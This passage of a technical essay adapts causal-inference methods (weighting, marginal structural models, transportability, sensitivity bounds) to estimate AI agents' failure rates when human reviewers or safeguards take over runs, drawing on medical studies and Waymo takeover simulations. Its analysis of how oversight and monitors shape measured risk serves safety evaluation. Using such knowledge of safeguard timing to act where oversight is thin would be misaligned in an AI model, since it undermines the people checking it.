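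van Geloven and colleagues calculated all four risks for 2,045 Dutch patients who were starting dialysis, 749 of whom later received a kidney transplant. For a 50-year-old on hemodialysis, the chance of dying within ten years was about 43% with transplants as available at the time. The chance of dying or getting a transplant was 95%, and the chance of dying before a transplant was 34%. Without transplants, the risk of death would have been 59% to 62%, depending on the estimation method. A patient who asks for "the" ten-year risk could thus hear anything from 34% to 95%.

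Researchers often don't state which risk they mean. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 16 models that predict death on dialysis. For five models, researchers stopped counting deaths at transplantation, which implicitly targets the risk without transplants, but none of them explained this or discussed the assumption it needs. For three others, they counted deaths after transplantation, and for another three, they excluded patients who received a transplant. For the remaining five, they didn't report what they had done.

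### Dropping the runs that reviewers took over

Excluding runs in which a safeguard stepped in leaves only those where the agent worked alone. This gives an estimated failure rate of $226/8{,}100 = 2.79\%$, less than half the true rate of 6.8%. The exclusion disproportionately removes runs with a warning sign, which make up a fifth of all runs but only 6% of those without an intervention.

Weighting restores the mix. A run with a warning had a 0.25 chance of remaining untouched, and a run without one had a 0.95 chance, so the number of failures without takeovers is

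$$\frac{150}{0.25} + \frac{76}{0.95} = 600 + 80 = 680.$$

This is inverse probability weighting, with remaining untouched as the safeguard setting, and it needs the same three assumptions as before.

Consistency holds only if "takeover" has a clear meaning. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes interrupting an agent, which pauses or stops it, from taking control of its task. An interrupted agent might abort at once or finish its current step, and these options could have different failure rates.

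### When reviewers can step in more than once

The example has one warning and one decision, and van Geloven and colleagues assume for simplicity that treatment continues once it starts. But people who supervise agents often take control and then hand it back. In *ProSoftArena* (2026), a test of agents that use professional software, when the agent makes a critical error, a human expert takes control, fixes the problem and lets the agent continue.

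For runs like these, let $A_k=1$ if a person is in control at step $k$ and 0 if the agent is. Let $L_k$ be what the log contains about the run just before that choice, including any warning signs. A bar over a letter means the whole history up to that step. The run's weight is a product over its steps:

$$w = \prod_{k=0}^{K} \frac{1}{P(A_k=a_k \mid \bar A_{k-1}, \bar L_k)}.$$

For example, if the chance of a takeover was 10%, 50% and 20% at three successive checks, a run had a $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.36$ chance of getting through all three untouched. A run that did so therefore counts as $1/0.36 \approx 2.8$ runs.

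A *marginal structural model* uses these weights to predict the outcome under any sequence of safeguards. It is "structural" because it describes potential outcomes, and "marginal" because it averages over whatever warning signs appear later. The version that Sperrin and colleagues use for two time points is

$$\log \frac{P(Y(a_0,a_1)=1 \mid X_0)}{P(Y(a_0,a_1)=0 \mid X_0)} = \beta_0 + \beta_X X_0 + \beta_1 a_0 + \beta_2 a_1,$$

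where $X_0$ is what is known at the start. The analyst fits this equation to the weighted records, then sets $a_0$ and $a_1$ to zero to predict the risk without intervention. Later warning signs go into the weights but not into the equation, because nobody knows them when making the forecast.

Sperrin and colleagues use *stabilised* weights, which multiply $w$ by the probability of the same treatment sequence given only the starting features and earlier treatment. If later information did not affect who got treatment, every stabilised weight would be 1. The equation already includes the starting features, so the weights only correct for what happened afterwards.

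### A simulation with drop-in

Sperrin and colleagues tested the method on simulated patients with one risk factor, like cholesterol, and one treatment, like statins, each recorded at two times. Treatment at each time halved the odds of a bad outcome, and in most settings it also lowered the later value of the risk factor. Two scenarios resembled ordinary medical records. In these, each extra unit of the risk factor doubled the odds of treatment, and either 20% or 50% of patients were on treatment at each time. A third scenario resembled a randomised trial.

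They compared the marginal structural model with three simpler ones. One ignored treatment, one used only patients who were untreated at the start, and one included starting treatment as a predictor. They fitted each model to 10,000 patients and tested it on 100,000 others who never got treatment, repeating the process 1,000 times per setting.

With ordinary records, the three simpler models all underestimated the risk without treatment, while the marginal structural model was well calibrated. In one setting with half the patients on treatment, a doctor who treated everyone with a predicted untreated risk above 40% would treat 29.2% of patients using the marginal structural model, about 15% using either model that accounted only for starting treatment, and 2.9% using the model that ignored treatment.

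Sperrin and colleagues write in their abstract that every other model underestimated this risk in all scenarios, but in their simulated trial, the model that included treatment at the start was also well calibrated. This is expected, because nobody in that trial who started without treatment got it later. If a company can prevent reviewers from joining a run after it starts, the simpler methods are enough.

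The simulation was an easy test of the marginal structural model in one respect, because the simulated doctors acted only on recorded information. Sperrin and colleagues call unmeasured confounding a significant threat in real records.

### Warning signs that an earlier safeguard changed

Comparing runs with the same warning signs, instead of using weights, can hide the benefit of a safeguard that works by preventing those signs.

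Suppose a company randomly gives half its runs an early check, in which a person corrects the agent's plan and hands control back. A warning sign later appears in 40% of the runs without the check and 10% of the runs with it. If no safeguard takes over after that, runs with the warning sign fail 30% of the time and runs without it fail 1% of the time, whether or not they had the check. In that case, the check reduces the overall failure rate from 12.6% to 3.9%.

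An analyst who compares runs with the same warning status will find the same failure rate with and without the check, 30% for runs with a warning and 1% for runs without one, and will conclude that the check does nothing. The check may even look harmful if some tasks are harder than they appear in the log, because a run that still develops a warning after someone corrected the plan is probably on an unusually hard task.

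Ignoring the warning sign doesn't work either if reviewers use it to decide whether to take over later. Suppose they again take over 75% of runs with a warning and 5% of the others. Among untouched runs, the failure rate is about 5.3% without the check and 1.8% with it, both less than half the correct rates. Weighting untouched runs by $1/0.25$ if they had a warning and $1/0.95$ if they didn't gives the correct rates of 12.6% and 3.9%. The weights correct for the warning sign's effect on takeovers but keep the check's effect on the warning sign.

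### Predicting when people will step in

The weights require a model of when people take over. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) built one in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, though their purpose was to let agents ask for help at the right moment. They recorded 20 people doing 400 web tasks with an agent, then trained language models to predict at each step whether the user would intervene, given the history, the current page and the agent's proposed action. The probability of that intervention is in the denominator of the weight. However, the models output only a decision to continue or ask the user, and the researchers graded them on accuracy and timing. Weighting would need well-calibrated probabilities.

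The recordings also show why such a model should include the user's habits. Guo and colleagues found four groups of users. Some rarely intervened, some took over late and kept control, some stepped in often, and some made short corrections and handed the task back. The same mistake by the agent could therefore prompt one user to take over but not another. If cautious users also bring harder tasks, leaving the user out of the model would bias the estimate.

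### Testing predictions on runs with takeovers

A company may also want to test a model that predicts, at the start of a run, how likely the agent is to fail if nobody intervenes. *Prediction Under Interventions* gives a method for the medical version of this problem. Keogh and van Geloven use each patient's data only until the patient departs from the treatment plan being studied. They call this cutoff *artificial censoring*. For predictions without treatment, a patient who starts treatment in year three contributes only the first two years. They then apply the stepwise weights to the remaining records. The analyst must estimate these weights from the test data, since treatment decisions there may differ from those in the data used to build the predictor.

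They compared this with the common shortcut of testing only on people who followed the plan throughout. Each simulation had 3,000 patients with five visits each, and about 53% of patients started treatment at some point. The table gives averages over 1,000 simulations for predictions of untreated risk. The true values come from simulating the same patients without treatment.

| | True value | Only people never treated | Censoring and weighting |
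|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate predictor: actual events / predicted events | 1.002 | 1.145 | 1.002 |
| Accurate predictor: AUC | 0.571 | 0.629 | 0.572 |
| Predictor that overestimates: actual events / predicted events | 0.858 | 0.973 | 0.857 |

The shortcut made an accurate predictor seem to underestimate risk, and nearly hid the fault in one that overestimated it. This error is in the opposite direction from the agent example, where dropping the runs that reviewers took over made the agent look too safe. Sicker patients in the simulation were also more likely to get treatment, which on its own would make the untreated group look too healthy, but the timing of treatment had the opposite effect. Someone who has a heart attack in year one can't leave the untreated group by starting treatment in year three, while someone who stays healthy can. Early events are therefore over-represented among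 people who were never treated. An agent log can contain both distortions, so an analyst can't assume that dropping runs gives a lower bound on the failure rate.

Keogh and van Geloven also broke the assumptions on purpose, for example by leaving out a factor that influenced treatment. The weighted results were then biased, but in 110 of 128 comparisons they were less biased than the shortcut's results.

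They then applied the method to 43,190 people on the US waiting list for a liver transplant, updating the weights every 30 days. The average predicted three-year risk of death or removal from the list because of worsening health was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. The weighted number of these events was 0.98 times the predicted number without a transplant and 1.06 times the predicted number with one. The predictor was much better at ranking patients by their risk without a transplant (AUC 0.78) than with one (AUC 0.55).

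### Why long runs are hard

Each step multiplies the weight by at least 1, so weights grow with the length of the run. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 20% at a step with a warning sign and 0.5% at any other step. A run with no takeover then gets the following weight.

| Steps | No warnings | Warnings at a tenth of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 | 15 |
| 200 | 2.7 | 214 |
| 400 | 7.4 | about 46,000 |

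At 400 steps, a single untouched run with many warnings could determine the whole estimate, and most logs would contain no such run. Small errors in the takeover model also compound with each step. If the true chance of staying untouched is 98% per step and the model's estimate is 97%, a 100-step run gets 2.8 times the correct weight.

Even rare interventions can affect most long runs. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If each prompt had an independent 3% chance of refusal, fewer than 5% of sessions with 100 prompts would have no refusals. Refusals probably cluster in certain sessions, so the real share is likely higher, but a log of long sessions could still contain few without a refusal.

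An analyst can forecast over a shorter period, as van Geloven and colleagues suggest when nearly everyone with some characteristic eventually gets treatment. The liver study made new predictions every 90 days for people still waiting, and an agent developer could forecast the next 50 steps from several checkpoints. These forecasts don't directly give the failure rate of a whole run. The analyst may also be able to estimate the effect of a smaller change. Keogh and van Geloven advise evaluating only strategies that a sufficiently large group in the data followed. For an agent, that could mean estimating what happens if reviewers ignore mild warnings, rather than what happens if they never step in.

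### Simulating the rest of the run

Developers of self-driving cars have tried to calculate what would have happened each time if the human driver had not taken over. The best-documented early example is from 2020, when Waymo still did most of its testing with a trained driver behind the wheel. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) analyses 6.1 million miles driven in the Phoenix area, nearly all in 2019.

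Whenever the driver took control, the researchers simulated what the car's software would have done next, using the position, speed and sensor data from just before the takeover. They used the software version from the day of the event, because later versions had learned from these same events. They then checked whether the simulated car overlapped with any other road user's recorded path. If it did, they replaced that road user's recorded movements with a model of how a person would brake or swerve, and checked again.

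More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in simulation, but the rest more than doubled the number of contacts counted. The cars had 20 actual contacts, including minor ones such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. In simulation, another 27 would have happened if the driver hadn't intervened, for a total of 47. In two of the actual contacts, the driver had made the outcome milder, so Schwall and colleagues counted the simulated version instead and reported 18 actual and 29 simulated events. Of the eight events severe enough to set off an airbag, five were simulated.

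The hardest part is predicting how other people would have reacted, which *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes as critical to knowing whether a collision would have occurred. Suppose the software would have slowed for a pedestrian, but the driver took over and kept going. The driver behind had no reason to brake in the recording, so in a simple replay that car hits the slower simulated car. *AETHER* (2026), a test environment for self-driving software, gives an idea of the size of this error. When other vehicles reacted instead of repeating their recorded movements, the rate of collisions that weren't the tested car's fault fell by 0.28 across 656 paired tests. Under simple replay, 98% of such collisions with vehicles were rear-end.

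Waymo addressed this with models of human reactions. The models gave one fixed response to each situation, although real drivers differ in attention and reaction time. Some cases also required a judgement about the person. In one, a car was coming the wrong way down the road at night. Schwall and colleagues assumed that its driver was too impaired or tired to swerve, so the simulation ended with a 29 mph impact.

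Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles through June 2026 without anyone to take over, so it can now directly measure how they drive without that safeguard. But the software has changed too much since 2019 for those miles to verify the old simulations.

Waymo only had to simulate a few seconds after each takeover, whereas an interrupted agent might have worked for another hour. But if the whole task takes place in a simulated environment, a developer can run it both with and without the intervention. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses a simulated office where an AI supervisor may replace one of the agent's irreversible actions. The agent then continues alone. The supervisor loses credit both for missing a mistake and for disrupting a run that would have succeeded.

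Safeguards that step in partway through a run may often disrupt it. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) compares the same question-answering tasks with and without an AI critic that interrupts the agent. In one case, the agent immediately gave the correct English term, "gweilo", but after three interruptions it answered in Chinese characters, which counted as wrong. In one set of runs, the critic turned 11 successes into failures and 7 failures into successes. Some of these changes could be due to chance. If the critic caused all of them, the agent would have failed four fewer times without it.

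## What if the traffic differs as well as the safeguards?

The estimates so far assume that the target deployment gets the same mix of requests as the source data. Companies often break this assumption on purpose by releasing a system to their own staff or a few trusted customers before opening it to everyone. In the invented pilot, 20% of requests were risky. Suppose the company expects 40% after a public launch and also plans to review fewer of them. Both changes would raise the failure rate above the pilot's 1.48%.

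*Transportability* means the conditions under which an analyst can take a quantity learned in one population and compute it for another. For failure rates, the added assumption is that requests with the same recorded features fail equally often in the source and the target under each safeguard setting:

$$P_{\text{target}}(Y(a)=1 \mid X=x) = P_{\text{source}}(Y(a)=1 \mid X=x).$$

The share of risky requests can change, as long as risky requests still fail 10% of the time without review. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) states this condition for medical researchers who use old records to predict how patients would have fared without a new treatment. The researchers need the condition only for the risk without treatment, because they can observe what happens with the treatment. Similarly, a company that has just started reviewing every request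 only has to assume that the failure rate of unreviewed risky requests has stayed the same.

Some studies assume less. *Towards causally interpretable meta-analysis* (Dahabreh, Petito and colleagues, 2020) requires only that the average difference in outcomes between two treatments is the same in both populations for people with the same features. This assumption is enough to estimate how many failures review prevents, but not how many will occur. If risky requests from the public failed 13% of the time without review and 5% with it, instead of 10% and 2%, review would still prevent eight failures per hundred requests, but a forecast of total failures based on the lower rates would be too low.

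Positivity must now hold between the populations too, so every kind of request in the target must have had some chance of appearing in the source. Dahabreh and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 11 trials of a blood pressure drug for kidney disease. Only 6% of the participants were African American, and seven of the trials had none, so the pooled result has limited relevance for African American patients. A pilot almost entirely in English has the same limitation for a worldwide launch. Combining several pilots can sometimes fill the gap, just as one trial of mild hypertension and another of severe hypertension can cover both kinds of patient.

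### Selection diagrams

*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) introduced the *selection diagram* as a way to draw these assumptions. It is a causal diagram with extra nodes, marked $S$, that point to every variable whose causes might work differently in the two populations. If no $S$ points to a variable, the analyst assumes it arises in the same way in both populations.

In this diagram, transport works:

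```
S ──► X (features) ─────────────► Y (failure)
           │                          ▲
           └────► A (safeguard) ──────┘
                      ▲
                      S
```

The target deployment differs from testing in both its requests and its safeguard policy. The analyst can account for both differences by averaging over the target's requests and setting the safeguards to those the target will use.

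In the next diagram, transport fails:

```
S ──► X (features) ─────────────► Y (failure) ◄── S
           │                          ▲
           └────► A (safeguard) ──────┘
                      ▲
                      S
```

The new arrow means that a request with the same features and safeguard might fail more or less often in the target. For example, the company might have updated the model since the pilot, customers might run the agent on files without backups, or the public might be more persistent than the staff who tested the system.

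Pearl and Bareinboim call a quantity transportable if the available data from both populations determine it uniquely in every causal model that fits the diagram. Under the second diagram, many different target failure rates fit the same data. More pilot requests would not help, because they contain no information about what changed. An analyst also cannot tell from the data which diagram is right as long as nobody has recorded failures in the target. An analyst who uses the first diagram is claiming to know that nothing outside $X$ and $A$ makes failure more or less likely after the launch.

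### One formula for both changes

Let $p(x)$ be the share of requests of kind $x$ in the source and $q(x)$ their share in the target. Let $\pi_a(x)$ be the probability that the target's policy gives such a request safeguard setting $a$. If that policy uses only the recorded features and perhaps a random number, the target's failure rate is

$$
\begin{aligned}
R &= \sum_x q(x) \sum_a \pi_a(x)\, P_{\text{target}}(Y(a)=1 \mid x) \\
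&= \sum_x q(x) \sum_a \pi_a(x)\, P_{\text{source}}(Y(a)=1 \mid x) \\
&= \sum_x q(x) \sum_a \pi_a(x)\, r_a(x).
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line uses the transport assumption. The third uses the three earlier assumptions about the source log, including that reviewers reacted only to what the log records. All the failure rates come from the source, and all the shares come from the target.

With 40% risky traffic and no review, the overall failure rate is $0.6 \times 1\% + 0.4 \times 10\% = 4.6\%$. If the company reviews half of the risky requests and none of the routine ones, risky requests fail $0.5 \times 2\% + 0.5 \times 10\% = 6\%$ of the time, and the overall rate is $0.6 \times 1\% + 0.4 \times 6\% = 3.0\%$.

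Multiplying and dividing by $p(x)\,e_a(x)$, the probability of seeing that kind of request with that setting in the source, gives the weighting version:

$$R = E_{\text{source}}\left[\frac{q(X)}{p(X)} \times \frac{\pi_A(X)}{e_A(X)} \times Y\right].$$

Each record's weight is the ratio of traffic shares times the ratio of safeguard probabilities. For the plan to review half of the risky requests, the pilot's records get these weights:

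| Kind of request | Review | Traffic ratio | Safeguard ratio | Weight | Failures in pilot | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | no | 0.75 | 1.11 | 0.83 | 720 | 600 |
| Routine | yes | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Risky | no | 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Risky | yes | 2 | 0.625 | 1.25 | 320 | 400 |

The total is 3,000 failures per 100,000 requests, or 3.0% again. Correcting for only the traffic or only the safeguards would give 2.0%. The changes reinforce each other, because both increase the share of unreviewed risky requests, which rises from 4% of traffic in the pilot to 20% after the launch.

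### Estimating the weights

A company that built randomness into its filter knows the safeguard probabilities exactly, but it still has to estimate how the traffic differs. Kato, Uehara and Yasui (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift*, study this joint problem, where both the cases and the policy change. Their doubly robust estimator predicts failures for a sample of target requests, which need no recorded outcomes, and then adds the weighted errors from the source:

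$$\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{j \in \text{target}} \sum_a \pi_a(X_j)\,\hat r_a(X_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i \in \text{source}} \hat w_i\,\big(Y_i - \hat r_{A_i}(X_i)\big).$$

Here $n_t$ and $n_s$ are the sizes of the two samples and $\hat w_i$ is the product of the two ratios.

When the traffic also differs, knowing the safeguard probabilities is not enough to correct a bad outcome model. Suppose the model again predicts 1.47% for everything. If the analyst corrects it with the exact review probabilities but no traffic ratio, the estimated failure rate without review is 2.8%, which is the pilot's rate, not the target's 4.6%. Including the traffic ratio gives the correct $1{,}474 - 284 + 3{,}410 = 4{,}600$ failures per 100,000.

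The ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ is hard to estimate directly when requests have many features. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) avoids this by pooling the two samples and fitting a model that predicts which sample each record came from. The *inverse-odds weight* is the predicted probability that a record came from the target, divided by the probability that it came from the source. Suppose the company collects 10,000 target requests, of which 4,000 are risky. The odds that a risky request came from the target are 4,000 to 20,000, or 0.2, and the odds for a routine request are 6,000 to 80,000, or 0.075. The source sample is ten times as large, so multiplying both odds by ten gives the traffic ratios of 2 and 0.75.

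With these samples, the 95% confidence interval around 4.6% runs from about 4.2% to 5.0%. It is about twice as wide as the earlier interval around 2.8%, because each unreviewed risky request now counts as ten requests instead of five. The unreviewed risky requests still account for most of the variance, so collecting more target requests would hardly narrow the interval.

Kato and colleagues tested the estimators on standard classification datasets, which they turned into logs of choices and rewards. On vehicle data, the doubly robust estimator had a mean squared error of 0.019 to 0.037, depending on which policy produced the log. The better of two weighting estimators had errors of 0.233 to 0.576. But on satellite images, when the logged choices were completely random, that weighting estimator did best, with an error of 0.022 compared with 0.154 for the doubly robust one. Each result averages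 only 20 runs with 800 records, so I take these results as evidence that weighting alone is erratic rather than as a ranking of the estimators.

### A correct predictor can get worse

A change in traffic also affects tests of a model that predicts which requests will fail. Without review, the pilot's correct risk score would have an average squared error of 0.026 on the pilot's traffic and 0.042 on traffic with 40% risky requests. The predicted probabilities are still correct, but the error rises because the outcomes of risky requests are less certain.

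Steingrimsson and colleagues call a feature like this a *prediction error modifier*, because the size of a model's errors varies with it. If such a feature is more common in the target, the performance measured in the source will not hold there. In their artificial example, errors are larger at higher values of one feature, and those values are more common in the target, so the error is 0.47 in the source and 0.74 in the target. In a simulation, a correctly specified model had an average error of 22.5 in the source and 45.8 in the target, and the inverse-odds weighted estimate of the target error was also 45.8.

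Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues developed a doubly robust version in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022). They tested it on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 people and ten features, and made a model wrong by leaving out its squared terms. The uncorrected source data gave a Brier score 12% too low. The table gives the bias of each corrected estimate.

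| What was wrong | Conditional loss | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Model of which sample a record came from | 0.08% | −2.9% | 0.05% |
| Model of the outcome | −9.4% | 0.07% | −0.15% |
| Both | −9.4% | −2.9% | −6.4% |

When both models were wrong, the doubly robust estimate was worse than weighting alone, because the weights were only slightly off and the bad outcome model added error. The doubly robust estimate had a bias of −1.1% when flexible curves replaced both models.

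Morrison and colleagues also used 25,825 participants in a lung cancer screening trial to estimate how well a cancer predictor would work for all Americans who met the trial's entry criteria. Their target sample was 189 people from a national survey, 36% of whom had not finished high school, compared with 6% in the trial. The corrected error estimates, 0.049 to 0.052, were substantially higher than the uncorrected one. Nobody followed the survey group to see who got cancer, so the researchers tested the method separately by splitting the trial into an artificial source and target. In that test, the uncorrected estimate was off by 11% on average and the corrected ones by less than 1%. This result supports the arithmetic but is not evidence for the transport assumption, which the split made true by construction.

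### What should X be when requests are free text?

The pilot has a single feature with two values, but real requests are text. The transport assumption is most plausible if $X$ is the full text, because the analyst then uses everything the user wrote. But the source and target would then barely overlap. For example, staff might mention internal project names that no customer would use. As with reviewers' choices, the easier it is to predict which sample a request came from, the more extreme some weights become, even if the words that distinguish the samples are unrelated to failure.

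A coarse label such as "risky" avoids this, but it may only be a proxy for whatever causes failures. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate the danger with the example of applying a Los Angeles trial's results to New York. If New Yorkers are older and age changes the treatment's effect, the analyst can weight each age group's effect by its share of New York's population. But suppose the analyst has no record of age, only of language proficiency, which varies with age but doesn't itself affect the outcome. The right adjustment then depends on why proficiency differs between the cities, which the recorded data can't show. If the ages are the same and New Yorkers just learn languages younger, the analyst should not reweight. If proficiency differs because the ages do, leaving the result unadjusted can be wrong.

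The same thing can happen with a risk label. Suppose the company's requests don't change after the launch, but a new version of the labelling program marks 40% of them as risky instead of 20%. The failure rate without review would still be 2.8%, but reweighting would wrongly raise the estimate to 4.6%. AI developers can prevent this mistake by running the same labelling program on both sets of requests.

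They can't as easily prevent a change in who sends the requests that get a given label. Suppose one in five of the pilot's risky requests came from determined attackers. Without review, the attackers' requests fail 42% of the time and the other risky requests fail 2% of the time, so risky requests as a group fail 10% of the time. After the launch, 40% of requests are still risky by the same label, but the attackers' share of them could differ. If it is one in twenty, because many chemistry students have joined, the failure rate across all requests without review is 2.2%. If it is two in five, the rate is 7.8%.

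$X$ should therefore include features that predict failure and might change in frequency, such as the topic, the language, the tools the agent can use and the account's history. Features that only reveal which sample a request came from can be left out. The choice also depends on what the target records contain. For example, a new product might store every message but have no account history yet. *Efficient Generalization and Transportation* (2023) considers targets that record only some of the source's features, and notes that features recorded only in the target may not help, because the source has no data on their effect.

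In principle, $X$ could be a single number, each request's probability of failure under a given safeguard setting. If a program predicted that probability perfectly, the analyst could reweight on the prediction alone. An imperfect prediction is another proxy, and can fail in the same way as the label.

### If the assumption is wrong

A company with several pilots can partly test the transport assumption. As Dahabreh and colleagues point out, if results transport from every study to the same target, the studies must agree with each other for people with the same features. If review cuts the failure rate on risky requests by eight percentage points in one pilot and two in another, at least one of those results won't transport. Agreement between pilots doesn't prove that the target will behave the same way.

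With only one pilot, the analyst can calculate how much the answer would change if the assumption were false by a stated amount. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, do this with an *exponential tilt*. For a failure scored 0 or 1, the tilt multiplies the odds of failure by $e^\eta$ at every value of $X$, where $\eta$ is a number the analyst chooses. The target's failure rate for requests of kind $x$ becomes

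$$r_a^*(x) = \frac{e^\eta\, r_a(x)}{1 - r_a(x) + e^\eta\, r_a(x)}.$$

Setting $\eta = 0$ restores the transport assumption, and $\eta = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$ doubles the odds of failure. In the example without review, this doubling raises the failure rate from 1% to 1.98% for routine requests and from 10% to 18.2% for risky ones. The overall rate rises from 4.6% to 8.5%. Halving the odds instead lowers the overall rate to 2.4%. The analyst can also start from the highest rate the company can tolerate. If that is 6%, the company's plan is acceptable as long as the odds in the target are no more than about a third higher than in the pilot.

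The data can't determine $\eta$, so the range needs a justification. Steingrimsson and colleagues suggest choosing the range from plausible overall rates in the target. In their example, they took a model that predicts death within ten years and transported it from heart surgery patients who had declined to join a randomised trial to those who had joined. Of those who declined, 18.6% had died. They considered target rates from half to twice that rate, which meant multiplying the odds by between about 0.4 and 3.5. The model's estimated squared error then ranged from 0.11 to 0.27. For chatbots, one reference point is the largest error that OpenAI attributed to changed conversations alone, a factor of about 2.5, although nobody had reweighted those conversations.

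The tilt also removes some of the protection of double robustness. In the version that Steingrimsson and colleagues apply to the surgery patients, the outcome model has to be correct even if the weights are correct.

An analyst who doesn't want to guess $\eta$ can calculate bounds instead. If the company trusts its failure rate for routine requests but knows nothing about the rate for risky ones after launch, the overall failure rate without review could be anywhere from 0.6% to 40.6%. A causal diagram can narrow this range. Suppose the company had recorded which pilot requests came from attackers and believes that only attackers' share of risky requests will change. The failure rate on risky requests must then lie between 2% and 42%, so the overall rate lies between 1.4% and 17.4%.

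Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, automate this kind of calculation. Their method searches for the causal model that gives a classifier the highest error in the target while still fitting the source data and the selection diagram. In one of their examples, a classifier is wrong 1% and 4% of the time in two source populations and 49% of the time in a particular target. The search finds a compatible target where it is wrong about 90% of the time. Another classifier, which uses only a feature that arises in the same way everywhere, has source errors of 3% and 5% and a worst case of about 5%. Choosing the classifier with the lower average source error would therefore select the one with the much higher worst-case error.

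They found a similar problem with images of handwritten digits, in which the colour usually matched the correct answer. If the link between colour and answer could change, an ordinarily trained classifier had a worst-case error of about 95%, compared with 25% for one trained on grey images. A failure predictor that has learned some quirk of the pilot's users could be equally fragile. However, the bounds depend on the diagram being correct. If it is missing an arrow, the true error can exceed the calculated worst case.

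### Joining several results into one forecast

The joint formula estimates one outcome of one system under new traffic and a new safeguard policy. Forecasts often need more steps, such as using a benchmark score to predict the quality of a product's drafts, then using that quality to predict the errors that remain after human review. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that good evidence for each step doesn't automatically support the whole chain.

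Reynolds lists five things that must match, or need a separately justified bridge, before two results can be combined: the system, the population of cases, the operating conditions, the outcome and the period. In an invented example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of fabricated citations in drafts from a product that searches for its own texts. Both results could be true while a fifth of the finished memos omit a controlling case, because neither study looked for omissions. In practice, vendors have advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases, but a later evaluation cited by Reynolds found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

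A chain can fail even when all five match. Let $B$ be a system's benchmark score, $D$ whether its draft has a defect, and $Z$ whether a defect remains after review. The correct calculation is

$$P(Z \mid B) = \sum_d P(Z \mid D=d, B)\, P(D=d \mid B).$$

A study of reviewers usually gives $P(Z \mid D)$ averaged over systems. This average is a safe substitute only if reviewers catch the same share of defects whichever system wrote the draft. If weak systems mostly invent citations, which reviewers catch easily, and strong systems mostly omit cases, which reviewers catch less often, using the average catch rate will underestimate how many defects remain in the strong systems' finished work.

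Reynolds accepts that existing theories of test validity can already represent these assumptions, and offers a checklist for finding the unstated ones. One could object that this just requires the two studies to match, but the checklist is useful here because the weights in the joint formula can't fix most of these gaps. The weights only change how much each record counts, so they can't turn data on fabricated citations into data on omitted cases, or data on the pilot's model into data on its successor.

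Reynolds also describes how to avoid the chain by sampling the firm's own requests and measuring defects in the finished, reviewed memos. This doesn't show whether the benchmark measures legal reasoning, but a firm doesn't need to know that to decide whether to use the product.

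## What if safeguards were assigned for reasons the logs do not show?

If reviewers in the invented pilot chose which risky requests to check using something the log doesn't record, such as a user's odd earlier messages, the 16,000 they checked would be more dangerous than the 4,000 they didn't. In this example, 20% of the checked risky requests would have failed without review, compared with 10% of the unchecked ones. Routine requests would still fail 1% of the time without review, whether or not a reviewer picked them. With no review anywhere, there would be 800 failures among routine requests, 400 among the risky requests left unchecked in the pilot and 3,200 among the risky requests checked in the pilot, for a total of 4,400, or 4.4% of all requests.

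Every estimator that adjusts for request type still gives 2.8%, because it applies the 10% rate to all risky requests. The 95% confidence interval still runs from about 2.6% to 3.0%. With a hundred times as many requests, it would run from about 2.78% to 2.82%.

The reviewers don't need to be very perceptive to cause an error this large. They checked 89% of the 3,600 risky requests that would fail without review and 78% of the 16,400 that wouldn't. The estimate misses 1,600 failures because of this difference of 11 percentage points.

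Replay can reveal the problem when failures are visible in the answers. For harm that happens later, the company needs a method that accounts for a possible hidden cue.

### A range instead of a single number

*Partial identification* means calculating the range of answers that fit both the data and some stated assumptions. The company knows that 1,120 of the pilot's 76,000 unreviewed requests failed. It doesn't know how many of the 24,000 reviewed requests would have failed without review, so the range depends on what it assumes about them.

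| Assumption about the reviewed requests | Their failures without review | Overall rate without review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 24,000 | 1.12% to 25.12% |
| Review never causes a failure | 360 to 24,000 | 1.48% to 25.12% |
| They would have failed half to twice as often as similar unreviewed ones | 840 to 3,360 | 1.96% to 4.48% |
| They would have failed one to two times as often | 1,680 to 3,360 | 2.80% to 4.48% |

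Without any assumptions, the range of possible failure rates is 24 percentage points wide because reviewers checked 24% of requests. Reviewing a smaller share of requests would narrow the range, but collecting more data at the same review rate would not.

The second row uses the 360 reviewed requests that failed. If review never causes a failure, those requests would also have failed without it. That assumption is plausible when failure means harmful help, but not when it means an unfinished task, since a reviewer can interrupt an agent that was about to succeed.

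The range in the third row comes from halving and doubling 1,680, the number of failures the reviewed requests would have had at the failure rates of unreviewed requests. It includes the true rate of 4.4%, but only because the hidden cue happens to double the failure rate of risky requests and no more. The upper end is also an estimate, with a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point.

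The last row adds the assumption that the requests reviewers picked were no safer than those they left alone. The usual estimate of 2.8% is then the lowest possible rate. A company that trusts its reviewers' judgement should treat 2.8% as the best-case failure rate without them.

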